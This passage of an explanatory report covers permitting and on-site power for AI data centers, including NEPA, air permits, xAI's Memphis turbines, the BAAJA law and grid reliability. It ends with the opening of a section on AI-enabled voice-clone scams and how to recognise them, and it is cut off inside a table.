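States also issue many of the permits that federal law requires, so a developer can satisfy several federal laws without dealing with a federal agency. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, EPA writes the main requirements, but a state or local agency usually reviews the application and decides whether to issue the permit.

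Reactors are the clearest exception, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, must license any new commercial reactor and approve the restart of a closed one. A data center that only buys power from an operating reactor may not need NRC approval, unless the contract outlasts the plant's license.

A new pipeline supplying a gas plant needs FERC's approval only if it is part of the interstate system. Amazon's planned fuel cells in Columbus, Ohio, would get their gas from a pipeline within the state, so state regulators oversee it. The 4.5-gigawatt gas plant planned for a data center campus in Homer City, Pennsylvania, needs a FERC certificate for its connecting line.

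Developers who fill in wetlands or streams generally need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Minor work can qualify for a nationwide permit, a general approval that the Corps writes in advance for a category of projects. Pipelines and power lines each have one. Projects on federal land also need approval from the agency that manages it. Fervo Energy, which is developing geothermal power for Google in Utah, needed the Bureau of Land Management's approval for its drilling sites.

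Any of these federal decisions can also trigger the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), as can a federal loan or grant that gives an agency enough control over the project. NEPA requires the agency to consider the environmental effects of its decision before making it. It isn't a permit, and the agency can still approve a harmful project.

The work required for a review varies widely. An agency can apply a categorical exclusion if the type of project normally has no significant environmental effect, and then no detailed study is needed. Otherwise it writes either a fairly short environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. DLN News (2025) cites a study that found reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years. Those figures presumably describe full statements, which the White House's environmental council has estimated are needed in fewer than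 1% of reviews. In 2023, Congress set limits of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement.

If no federal agency has a decision to make, there is no NEPA review, but some states have similar laws. Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants* uses California's law as its reference case and expresses the hope that no private project will need everything on the list.

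### Two plants compared

Suppose one developer wants to build a 500-megawatt gas plant on private farmland, and another wants to build a small nuclear reactor on Department of Energy land, each to supply a data center next door.

| Approval | Gas plant on private land | Reactor on federal land | Typical time or legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and siting | County and, in many states, a state siting board | Mostly the Energy Department, though state rules vary | Months to more than a year |
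| Lease of the land | None from the government | Energy Department | No standard time |
| Reactor license | None | NRC | About two years for a construction permit, plus a separate operating license |
| Air permit before construction | State or local air agency | Same, mainly for backup generators | Up to a year by law for a large source, often less for a small one |
| Water discharge permit | State, or EPA in a few states | Same | Developer applies at least six months before discharging |
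| Wetlands permit | Army Corps, if the project fills any | Same | About 45 days under a nationwide permit, months or longer otherwise |
| State water quality certification | State, if the project needs a wetlands permit | State, if a federal permit could lead to a discharge | Up to a year |
| Interstate pipeline certificate | FERC, if the connecting line is interstate | None | Often one to two years |
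| NEPA review | None without a federal decision | NRC and Energy Department | One year for an assessment, two for a full statement |
| Endangered species consultation | Only if a federal agency is involved | Federal wildlife agencies | 135 days for a formal consultation |

The developer can pursue many of these approvals at once, so the total time is much less than the sum of the rows. But most of the legal time limits start only when the agency decides the application is complete, and an agency can spend months asking for more information first.

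If the farmland has no wetlands and the gas comes from a pipeline within the state, the gas plant may need no approval from any federal agency. Its developer should allow about a year for the air permit. If a plant near the coast needs a federal permit, the state can block that permit if it conflicts with the state's coastal policies.

The reactor needs federal review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took roughly two years to review each of the construction permit applications for Kairos Power's test reactor in Tennessee and TerraPower's plant in Wyoming. President Trump has ordered the NRC to reach final decisions on new reactors within 18 months. Instead of a construction permit, the developer could apply for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation but requires a more complete design at the start.

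### What an air permit decides

A developer needs an air permit before it starts building because pollution controls are easier to design into a plant than to add later. Under New Source Review, the requirements depend on how much the plant could emit and how clean the local air is. A large plant must use the best available controls in an area with clean air, and it faces stricter rules in an area that already violates a federal air standard. Smaller plants get a simpler permit under state rules. A plant usually counts as large if it could emit at least 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant per year, depending on the type of plant, and the threshold is lower in the most polluted areas.

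Pollution controls can greatly reduce a gas plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can make asthma worse. An efficient 500-megawatt plant running all year would burn about 30 trillion British thermal units of gas. It would emit nearly 1,400 tons of nitrogen oxides if its exhaust contained 25 parts per million of them, but about 110 tons with a catalyst that cuts the concentration to 2 parts per million.

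State agencies have less experience permitting data centers' main power plants than the number of data centers suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 but only 184 air permits for them, with 21 applications pending. The vast majority of those permits covered diesel backup generators.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines without an air permit at its Colossus data center in southwest Memphis, near mostly Black neighborhoods with a long history of industrial pollution. Officials initially treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, photographed 35 turbines from the air and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000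 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines and limited their combined nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. That is at least 80% less per turbine than the law center's estimate for the turbines without pollution controls. The law center appealed the permit on behalf of local groups.

xAI had a strong reason not to wait. It says that it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, so a permit that took a year would have taken three times as long as the construction. The company argued that its turbines were temporary and legal. But the neighbors had to breathe the exhaust during those months, and they had no chance to comment before the turbines started.

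The dispute then spread to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where xAI installed more turbines for a second data center. Mississippi's regulator also allowed temporary turbines to run without a permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines there. The following month, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court over the turbines that had run without a permit.

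In a January 2026 rule on new gas turbines, EPA weakened the argument for the exemption by stating that being portable or temporary doesn't exempt a turbine from air permits. The rule also set a looser emissions standard for turbines that stay in one place for two years or less. Neither change shortens the wait for the permanent 500-megawatt plant, but the rule makes it harder to run rented turbines without a permit in the meantime.

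Another EPA change could help the gas plant more. In September 2025, the agency said companies without an air permit could start building the parts of a project that don't emit pollution, and that it planned to write this into its regulations. The gas plant's developer could put up offices and other buildings while the state reviewed the turbines. This might save a few months if those buildings would otherwise hold up the project. The change would make no real difference to the reactor, which can't start its main construction without the NRC's permission.

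The objection is that a state official who doubts the location will find it harder to refuse a permit after the developer has spent $200 million building there. EPA answers that the developer takes the risk of a refusal. That is true legally, but political pressure to approve a half-built project reduces that risk.

### The July 2025 order and federal sites

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", on July 23, 2025. It covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, according to the Compute Law Blog. It also covers the power plants and lines that serve those projects.

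POWER Magazine reports that the order directs agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for data center projects, and the Army Corps to write a nationwide permit for them. Agencies can list projects on a public federal dashboard that tracks their progress. The order also tells agencies to presume that a loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't by itself trigger a NEPA review.

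Most of this is irrelevant to the gas plant on private land. A nationwide permit would help if the developer needed to fill a small wetland, and the presumption about loans would help if it borrowed from the government. The order is more useful to the reactor's developer because an exclusion might cover the lease or a new power line, though the new reactor itself is unlikely to qualify for one.

Two other changes in 2025 made NEPA reviews easier for agencies. The White House's environmental council withdrew its NEPA regulations, so each agency now writes its own. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. For example, when FERC reviews a pipeline, it may not need to consider the emissions of a data center the pipeline supplies.

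The day after the order, the Energy Department named four of its sites for data centers with power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The law firm Pillsbury called the program a key opportunity for developers to build on federal land.

These sites could save time for the reactor, because the department already has decades of data on their soil, water and wildlife, and people nearby are used to nuclear work. The gas plant could easily take longer there, because the developer would need a federal lease and probably a NEPA review that it could avoid on private land. A federal site might still be worthwhile for the gas plant if it had spare transmission lines or the developer could not find enough private land.

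### What BAAJA changes

BAAJA changes how agencies review projects and what courts can do afterward. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the November version of the bill, describes NEPA as a procedure that doesn't mandate "a particular outcome". Courts had already interpreted NEPA this way.

The larger changes reduce the number of reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill as introduced would let an agency combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project. The agency could also skip its own study if a state, tribal or other federal review served the same purpose. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

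BAAJA also sets deadlines. Earthjustice (2026), which opposed the bill, found that the November version appears to give agencies one year to decide on any federal permit that doesn't need an assessment or an impact statement. The bill's NEPA section defines an authorization as a decision "issued by a Federal agency", so that section's rules don't seem to cover air permits issued by states.

The law's effects on the two examples would probably be as follows.

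| BAAJA provision | Gas plant on private land | Reactor on federal land |
|---|---|---|
| More ways to avoid a detailed NEPA study | No effect without a federal decision | Could shorten the review of the lease or a power line |
| One-year deadline for simpler federal permits | Could help with a difficult wetlands permit | Little effect on the reactor license, which normally needs a detailed study |
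| Nationwide water permits last 10 years instead of 5 | Less risk that the rules change during construction | Same |
| Exclusion for upgrades to existing gas pipelines | Saves time if an interstate pipeline needs more capacity | None |
| New nuclear hearing procedures and deadlines | None | Probably a faster license |
| Limits on NEPA lawsuits | None for a state air permit | Fewer interruptions after approval |

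The pipeline exclusion could matter a lot to some gas plants. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, supports the exclusion because the pipelines already exist. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), a letter from dozens of environmental law scholars, lists the exemption of gas pipelines from review among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions. The letter also lists a "fast lane" for gas-powered data centers.

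### Fewer lawsuits, and weaker ones

Before BAAJA, opponents generally had six years to challenge a federal environmental review, and a court that found a serious flaw could cancel the project's approval. They now have 150 days, and Joule Post reports that only people who commented during the public comment period can sue. If they win, the court can send the review back to the agency for correction but can't cancel the approval.

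The shorter deadline is the least controversial part. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer and a fierce critic of the bill, wrote in an October memo that 150 days is "more than enough time" for people who took part in the review to decide whether to sue. Most cases also go straight to a federal appeals court, which removes one stage. Opponents of an NRC license already had 60 days to file in an appeals court, so for the reactor, the new limit mainly affects lawsuits over the Energy Department's decision to lease the land.

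The loss of a real remedy is more serious. Bookbinder (2026), in *Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, argues that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews if the worst consequence is more work while construction continues. A developer could finish a plant before the agency corrected its study. Supporters can reply that NEPA never required an agency to choose the cleanest option, so a missing chapter shouldn't stop a project for years. That is a fair point about small errors, but it doesn't justify letting construction continue when a review overlooked the main danger, which the new rule also allows.

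Bookbinder notes that agencies can also ignore scientific research that appears after they announce a review. A two-year review of a new type of reactor could therefore leave out important findings.

None of these limits applies to a challenge to the gas plant's air permit under state law. The rules for such a challenge vary by state, and they matter more than BAAJA to a developer who fears lawsuits.

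### Permits that are hard to take back

Under BAAJA, once a project has all the federal permits it needs, agencies can't revoke or reopen them except in specific circumstances, such as urgent harm to human health or the environment. This doesn't shorten the review for either example, but it makes borrowing money for the reactor safer because the next president could less easily withdraw its approval.

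Wind and solar developers had the strongest case for this protection. In December 2025, the Trump administration suspended leases to stop existing offshore wind projects, according to *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster permitting. After federal judges repeatedly rejected its attempts to halt projects, the administration started paying developers to abandon offshore wind farms, according to *Energy Spotlight Permitting Certainty* (2026) by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group. Senators resumed negotiations on permitting in March 2026 only after the Interior Department said it was processing solar and onshore wind permits.

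An agency can discriminate without rejecting anything because, as IFP explains, officials can keep a review from starting by never declaring the application complete. BAAJA sets deadlines for that step too. It also lets developers sue if an agency treats their type of project worse than others. They can cite a fall in approvals as evidence. The November changes lengthened the comparison period from five years to ten so that the Trump administration's own record would not set the standard. The government can respond by offering a lawful reason for the pattern, according to the *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* by Democratic staff of the Senate ENR and EPW committees, which negotiated the bill.

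The same protection applies to polluting projects. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) notes that it has no exception for permits that a previous administration issued illegally. An exception that let a court decide whether a permit was illegal would have been easy to add. Camacho and colleagues warn that the provision would protect gas-powered data centers for as long as they run.

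The July 2025 order treats energy sources less equally than BAAJA does. It favors gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" plants, meaning those that can run steadily when needed. Wind and solar farms don't fit that description. The technical argument for the distinction is that data centers run day and night. But a solar farm with batteries can often open sooner than a gas plant with new turbines, so a policy meant to deliver power quickly shouldn't exclude it.

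### Is faster permitting worth the cost?

Supporters of BAAJA argue that the country needs many more power plants and power lines, and that slow reviews delay clean projects as well as dirty ones. IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive permitting bill yet and predicts it will lower energy bills. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) reports that unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. Even Earthjustice praised the parts that expand the grid and speed up clean energy.

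The state's air permit controls much of the pollution from a data center's own gas plant, so this argument doesn't apply to that pollution. BAAJA could make it somewhat worse by helping more gas plants get pipelines. The larger loss is probably public participation. A family that first hears about a federally approved plant when construction starts can no longer bring a NEPA case, because nobody in the family commented on it. A law that allows only commenters to sue should also require agencies to notify neighbors early and directly.

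The deadlines may only work if the agencies have enough staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must provide enough money to rebuild the agencies if it wants them to handle permits well. An office with too few biologists can meet a one-year deadline by approving weak applications or by rejecting anything complicated. Neither helps a developer with a good but highly unusual project, such as a small reactor.

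### How much delay do federal permits cause?

Easing permit requirements would speed up the gas plant very little. If its turbines take four years to arrive and its air permit takes one, the developer can get the permit while waiting for the turbines, so abolishing the permit would not make the plant open any earlier. Planning and permits take three and a half years or more in PJM, but that includes state approvals and ordinary planning as well as federal permits.

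An air permit can delay a power plant if the company can get turbines quickly. If xAI can rent portable turbines within three months, a permit that takes a year delays it by nine months. Air permits therefore matter most to developers in the greatest hurry, who often use smaller turbines that pollute more without good controls. States could reduce the delay by hiring more engineers to review applications, or by writing a standard permit for turbines that meet a strict emissions limit.

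The federal permits most likely to delay a gas plant are those for its pipeline. A short connection within one state doesn't need FERC's approval, but a new interstate line can need a FERC certificate, a wetlands permit from the Corps, and the consent of several federal agencies whose land it crosses. For example, Energy Transfer is developing the Desert Southwest pipeline across Arizona, New Mexico and Texas, partly to serve data centers. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could cross land managed by three federal agencies. Even so, a developer who starts early may have the pipeline ready before the turbines arrive.

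Connecting to the grid can also take years, but a plant that serves only its own data center may need just a study by the local utility.

The reactor is different because its federal license is one of the slowest steps. If licensing takes two years and construction takes four, cutting licensing to 18 months would save six months, or about 8% of the total. Few companies have built a small commercial reactor, so construction mistakes could easily add more than six months.

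BAAJA does much of what the White House asked for on permitting, but a developer who wants gas turbines on private land in 2027 will still mostly be waiting for a manufacturer to deliver them and a state air agency to permit them.

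## Does on-site power protect households and the grid?

The White House expects on-site power to speed up construction and make the grid more reliable. It is mostly right about speed, at least for gas engines, small turbines and fuel cells. Reliability depends on how the data center connects to the grid. A data center that uses the grid only when its own plant breaks down can cost its neighbors more than one that buys all its power from the utility and pays its full share. Data centers could also avoid straining the grid by cutting their electricity use for a few dozen hours a year, which would often be cheaper than building a plant.

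### Off the grid, backed up by it, or supplying it

The owner of a data center with no grid connection pays for its power plant and any spare equipment, and takes the risk that the plant won't work, as S&P Global (2026) points out. If the plant fails on the hottest afternoon of the year, the computers may go down, but the failure doesn't cut power to households. The data center also doesn't raise the regional price of capacity. But it pays nothing toward shared lines, so where the grid has spare capacity, households miss the savings that a large new customer can bring.

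Other data centers have their own plant but want the grid as a backup. The utility has to keep lines and power plants ready for a customer that rarely uses them. Suppose the hypothetical 600-megawatt data center's plant is out of service 5% of the time. If the utility charged only for the electricity used, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would collect about $26 million a year. But 600 megawatts of capacity costs about $71 million a year at PJM's latest auction price, not counting lines. Other customers would have to make up the difference unless the utility also charged a standby fee. The owner could avoid most of that fee by agreeing to shut down the computers whenever the plant fails, which is roughly what FERC's non-firm service in PJM allows.

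If such a plant fails at peak demand and the data center has no such agreement, the grid must supply another 600 megawatts when spare capacity is lowest. A plant made up of many small engines is less likely to fail completely. But a gas pipeline problem during a cold snap could stop every engine, probably on a night when the grid is also short of power.

Sharing the cost of transmission is also difficult. Texas bases each customer's share on its demand at summer peaks, so a data center that ran its own plant during those peaks could avoid much of the charge and still use the lines for the rest of the year. In the Texas model by Zhou and colleagues, households pay more when data centers don't help pay for transmission.

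A data center that can also send power to the grid could help its neighbors most. An 800-megawatt plant beside the hypothetical data center could sell 200 megawatts to other customers, or more if the data center cut its own use during a shortage. But if the whole plant failed, the grid would lose those 200 megawatts and might have to supply the data center's 600 as well. The owner would pay for standby service like any other customer with a backup connection. The grid operator would also have to study the plant before it could export power, which takes time.

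Zhou and colleagues' model is decent evidence that gas plants built beside data centers help households. Almost all of the savings come from lower wholesale prices. The part of the price increase due to transmission falls only from 0.52 to 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour, because the network still has to work if a line fails. The plants in the model feed the shared network, so the result doesn't apply to a plant that serves only its own data center. The result also depends on what the plants cost. If gas plants at data centers cost 50% more than plants elsewhere, the model adds nearly as much transmission as it does without them.

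A data center that starts off the grid can connect to it later. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run entirely on its own 366-megawatt gas plant for five years, and then the local utility will probably seek approval to connect the plant to its grid. Regulators should set the terms for a later connection before they approve an off-grid project. Otherwise, neighbors could lose their protection when the site connects, which could happen in El Paso after five years.

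### How much on-site power exists?

US developers have planned roughly 90 gigawatts of on-site power across 59 data centers, according to Thomas's Cleanview survey, *Bypassing the Grid*. They have announced 92% of that capacity since the start of 2025.

The 2 gigawatts running by mid-2026 came from four projects, and xAI's turbines near Memphis made up three quarters of it. Even at full output all year, those four would supply only 9% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024. Another 1.2% of the planned capacity was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% had only been announced or was in early planning.

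Thomas expects about 3 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 a year later. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running worldwide in March and 114 planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. *The sprint* (2026), by the Dutch bank Rabobank, puts US plans at more than 130 gigawatts, over 80% of it gas, but cites a forecast that developers will complete only 22 to 32 gigawatts by 2030. That would still be about a quarter of new data center capacity.

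### Is it faster than waiting for the grid?

Builders can finish a data center in one to two years, while a grid connection takes three to seven. AEP Ohio told PJM in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of its 13 gigawatts of new data centers until the end of 2031. By contrast, xAI brought in gas generators on trailers in June 2024 and had its first computers running by early September.

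How much time a developer saves depends on the equipment. Most of these figures come from Rabobank.

| Equipment | Wait after ordering | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | As little as 90 days | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Gas engines | 1 to 2 years | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Small turbines based on aircraft engines | 1 to 2 years | About $1,000 for the turbines alone, in one order |
| Solar panels, without batteries | 1.5 to 3 years | $1,150 to $1,600 |
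| Large, efficient gas plants | 3 to 7 years | $2,300 to $2,500 |
| Small nuclear reactors | Early 2030s at the earliest | No commercial price yet |

The 90-day figure for fuel cells comes from Oracle, a customer of the leading manufacturer, Bloom Energy. Few other customers can expect to get them so quickly. Bloom makes about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year and hopes to reach 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but Oracle and OpenAI plan to use 2.45 gigawatts at a single campus in New Mexico. The price in the table for small turbines comes from Crusoe's order for 29 units from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment.

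Large turbines are the hardest to get. GE Vernova, the biggest US maker, has a backlog of 116 gigawatts and is now scheduling deliveries for 2031, according to Jaffe (2026). Siemens Energy has orders for another 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi has orders for 35. GE Vernova's backlog may be a bit less certain than it looks, because 63 gigawatts are reservations rather than firm orders, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports. The company is raising its output to 20 gigawatts a year and aims for 30 by 2030.

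A developer who gets the equipment can still have trouble securing a gas supply or an air permit. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have supplied gas to the Oracle and OpenAI campus, and Thomas now expects the project to miss its 2027 target. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius promised Microsoft computing power in nine stages, seven of which depend on a gas plant whose air permit has been hard to get.

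### What on-site power costs

Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. Much of the extra cost is for spare equipment. The bank assumes that an off-grid site needs 40% to 65% more capacity than it uses, so the hypothetical data center would buy 840 to 990 megawatts of engines. PJM aims for a reserve of about 20%, because thousands of customers can share the same spare plants.

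The hypothetical data center would pay an extra $25 million to $375 million a year for its own gas power. Thomas estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt each year, or at least $6 billion for one this size. Opening a month early would bring in about $500 million. Not all of that is profit, but it helps explain why developers accept expensive power.

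*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of that lost time. It models four ways to power an AI data center across the country: the grid, off-grid gas, and two off-grid designs with solar panels and batteries. The better solar design avoids converting direct current into alternating current and back. It is rarely the cheapest source of electricity, and the paper's figures imply an average cost of around 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. But this design becomes the cheapest option in 85% of locations when the model includes the computing a company loses while it waits for power, or in 55% if gas equipment arrives faster.

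That result depends heavily on how much the computing is worth and how quickly a developer can build a huge solar farm. Rabobank is more skeptical and considers solar and batteries a technically complex and expensive way to get the reliability a large data center needs. Newkirk and colleagues have shown that the approach could work on paper, but few developers have tried it, so it remains unproven in practice.

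On-site gas power sometimes costs less than grid power. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) found that an efficient off-grid gas plant in Texas would have cost 27% less than grid power at 2023 prices. Gas averaged only $2.63 per million British thermal units (Btu) that year, while Rabobank assumes $4.00 to $4.50. Small reactors would have cost 55% to 68% more than the grid, even after subsidies and sales of surplus power.

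The fastest equipment is also a poor choice for the long term. A later Rabobank report found that engines and small turbines need a major rebuild every ten years, which keeps their cost from falling below $74 to $84 per megawatt-hour. The cost of a large, efficient plant can fall to about $55 by its fifteenth year. This difference gives companies a reason to use small engines only temporarily and connect to the grid when they can.

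### Households still compete for gas and turbines

A data center that generates its own power from natural gas can still raise its neighbors' energy bills, because both use the same gas supply. Rabobank assumes that gas engines burn 8,000 to 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, while an efficient large gas plant burns just under 7,000. Running a data center on engines therefore uses roughly a quarter more gas than supplying it from such a plant on the grid.

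If developers built 25 gigawatts of engines and ran them around the clock, they would burn about 5% as much gas as the country uses now. It is hard to predict how much this would raise gas prices because producers would respond by drilling more. Zhou and colleagues' model can't estimate the increase because the gas price is one of its inputs. Any price increase would also affect households that heat with gas, including those in states with no data centers.

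On-site plants also compete with utilities for equipment. Foley's *The Queue Before the Queue* lists the long wait for turbines as one reason new gas plants have become so expensive. Utilities pass that cost on to their customers. The turbine shortage also makes existing gas plants more valuable, so their owners can ask for higher prices.

It is unclear how much of this is due to on-site power. Thomas found only one on-site project that plans to use the large turbines utilities usually buy. Rabobank lists these large turbines as the biggest category, at 27 gigawatts, but probably because it also counts plants that would connect to the grid. *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech* (Hitchcock, 2026) cites a finding that on-site plants for data centers make up more than a third of the gas capacity in development nationwide, and that two thirds of the projects have no turbine manufacturer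 yet, so many of them will never compete for turbines.

The data centers would need a lot of gas and equipment even if they all connected to the grid. On-site power somewhat increases that need because each site needs its own spare engines, and small engines waste more fuel. But it reduces the need for transmission lines, which also take years to build.

### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

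A data center could use the grid and cut back when demand peaks, instead of building a plant to supply it all year. The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Norris and colleagues. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 large grid areas, which cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new demand to every hour and calculated how much that new demand would have to drop to keep the total below the area's previous seasonal peak.

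"Rethinking Load Growth", a 2025 Duke University study, found that the country could add 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of the electricity they would otherwise use in a year. That equals shutting down completely for 22 hours, but in practice the cuts would be mostly partial and spread over about 85 hours. Cuts of 0.5% would make room for 98 gigawatts, and cuts of 1% would make room for 126 gigawatts.

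Pausing 0.25% of its computing would cost the hypothetical data center about $15 million to $18 million a year in revenue, which is less than the low end of the extra cost of on-site gas.

The Duke study doesn't check whether power lines can deliver the electricity, and Zhou and colleagues show that this omission matters. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of data centers near Houston leaves a shortage of about 0.16% of the electricity those data centers would use from May to October, which small cuts could cover. At Childress, adding only half a gigawatt leaves a shortage of about 23%. No company would build a data center that had to give up nearly a quarter of its power, so a site like Childress needs new lines or its own plant.

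Texas planners already count on data centers to use less electricity when asked. Lawson and colleagues report that the forecast for peak demand in summer 2026 was 3.7 gigawatts, or 4.6%, lower than the 2025 peak because the grid operator could curtail more data centers. The forecast doesn't prove that data centers will comply. The amount they could cut may be larger than 3.7 gigawatts if other demand was growing.

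Google has agreed to make some of its data centers flexible but warns that there are limits. Search, Maps, and cloud services for customers such as hospitals have to stay available. Old software can also make it hard to move or delay computing tasks. Training an AI model is easier to interrupt because the computers can save their progress and continue later. A company that mainly trains models could therefore offer much larger cuts in power use than one that answers users' questions all day.

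A data center can cut its use of the grid by running its own generators instead of stopping computation. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) notes that the grid operator sees only the change in the site's power draw. A data center that already has backup generators could use them for some of those 85 hours, if its air permit allows it. This would be much cheaper than building a plant to run all year.

### Backup generators in an emergency

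On May 18, 2026, the Department of Energy allowed PJM to make data centers and other large customers switch to their backup generators. PJM had asked for this the day before, when it expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve during an unusual spring heat wave. The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed the step only as a last resort to avoid cutting off customers. The order exempted hospitals, emergency services, water treatment plants and similar facilities, and it expired after three days.

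PJM had permission to order data centers to switch to backup power in May, and similar permission during a January storm, but says it didn't use either. It came fairly close, though. Dajewski (2026), in *Hot Weather Operations*, a PJM presentation, says the order would have been necessary if a large plant or critical power line serving the area around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia had failed.

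A harder test came on July 2, when demand in PJM would have reached a record of about 168 gigawatts if some customers hadn't cut back, and power plants with a combined capacity of 18.1 gigawatts were out of service. PJM warned large customers that they might have to switch to their generators within 15 minutes, but it never gave the order, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026). Customers whom PJM pays to use less power in an emergency had cut demand by about 6.1 gigawatts, and plants running beyond their normal pollution limits supplied roughly 3.25 gigawatts.

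The voluntary program may not be enough for much longer. In *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026), former FERC commissioner Mark Christie praised PJM's performance but pointed out that Virginia's largest utility is trying to connect 70 gigawatts of data centers. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, but PJM can't treat the generators as ordinary supply because they don't count as capacity under the May order. They could prevent a blackout, but they don't lower the capacity price that households pay.

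Data centers can also cause trouble for the grid if they switch to backup generators without warning. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing 3.8 gigawatts from the grid on July 22, the largest such event in PJM's history. The drop was two and a half times as large as in the 2024 incident. A planned reduction of that size would have been very useful during the heat wave three weeks earlier.

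## What would stronger federal action against AI-enabled scams involve?

The most useful federal help would probably be more investigators and faster ways to stop payments. Fraud is already a serious federal crime with or without AI, but many scammers are abroad and the money moves within hours. Most of the scam bills in Congress would add penalties or offenses instead. None of the main bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, although the House has passed one that would let local police spend federal grants on fraud cases.

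### How a scam works

Suppose a scammer wants $9,000 from a retired man in Ohio. The scammer gets his number from a leaked list, learns from social media that he has a granddaughter in college, and copies her voice from a short video she posted. The man then gets a call in which she seems to be crying. She says that she caused a car accident, that she's in jail, and that he mustn't tell her mother. A second caller, posing as her lawyer, explains how to pay the bail. The man wires the money or feeds cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk, and the scammers quickly move it through other accounts.

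The FBI calls this a distress scam in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026) reports that a mother told a Senate hearing in July 2026 about a similar scam, in which criminals cloned her daughter's voice and demanded a ransom.

AI makes almost every step of a scam before the payment easier. A chatbot can write a message that mentions the target's church or employer, and translate it into fluent English for a scammer who speaks little. The FBI reports that investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, along with fake videos of celebrities and company bosses. Live video is harder to fake. In some job interviews with faked applicants, the applicant's lips don't match the sound, or a cough is out of sync with the video.

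AI helps scammers less with collecting the money, which still requires a bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a courier. A bank can therefore stop a scam by blocking a suspicious transfer, without knowing whether the voice on the phone was real.

### Can people recognize a fake?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The grandfather knows his granddaughter's voice better than these listeners knew the speakers, but he hears her crying over the phone and isn't expecting a fake. Cloning tools have also had more than a year to improve since the study.

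AI may be even more useful to scammers in long text conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) describes a trial in which volunteers chatted for a week with either an AI or a human. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. This suggests that scam operations could replace many of the workers who now type these messages. However, the trial was small and the request was harmless, so it doesn't show how many people would hand over their savings.

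Advice to listen for a robotic voice is therefore not much use. It's safer to hang up and call the granddaughter's own number, which works however good the clone is. A federal campaign in June 2026 took a similar approach by teaching people what government agencies and businesses "never ever" do. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, will never tell anyone to transfer money.

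### How much do people lose?

The FBI's figures for 2025 separate complaints that mention AI from the rest.

| | All complaints | Complaints identified as involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
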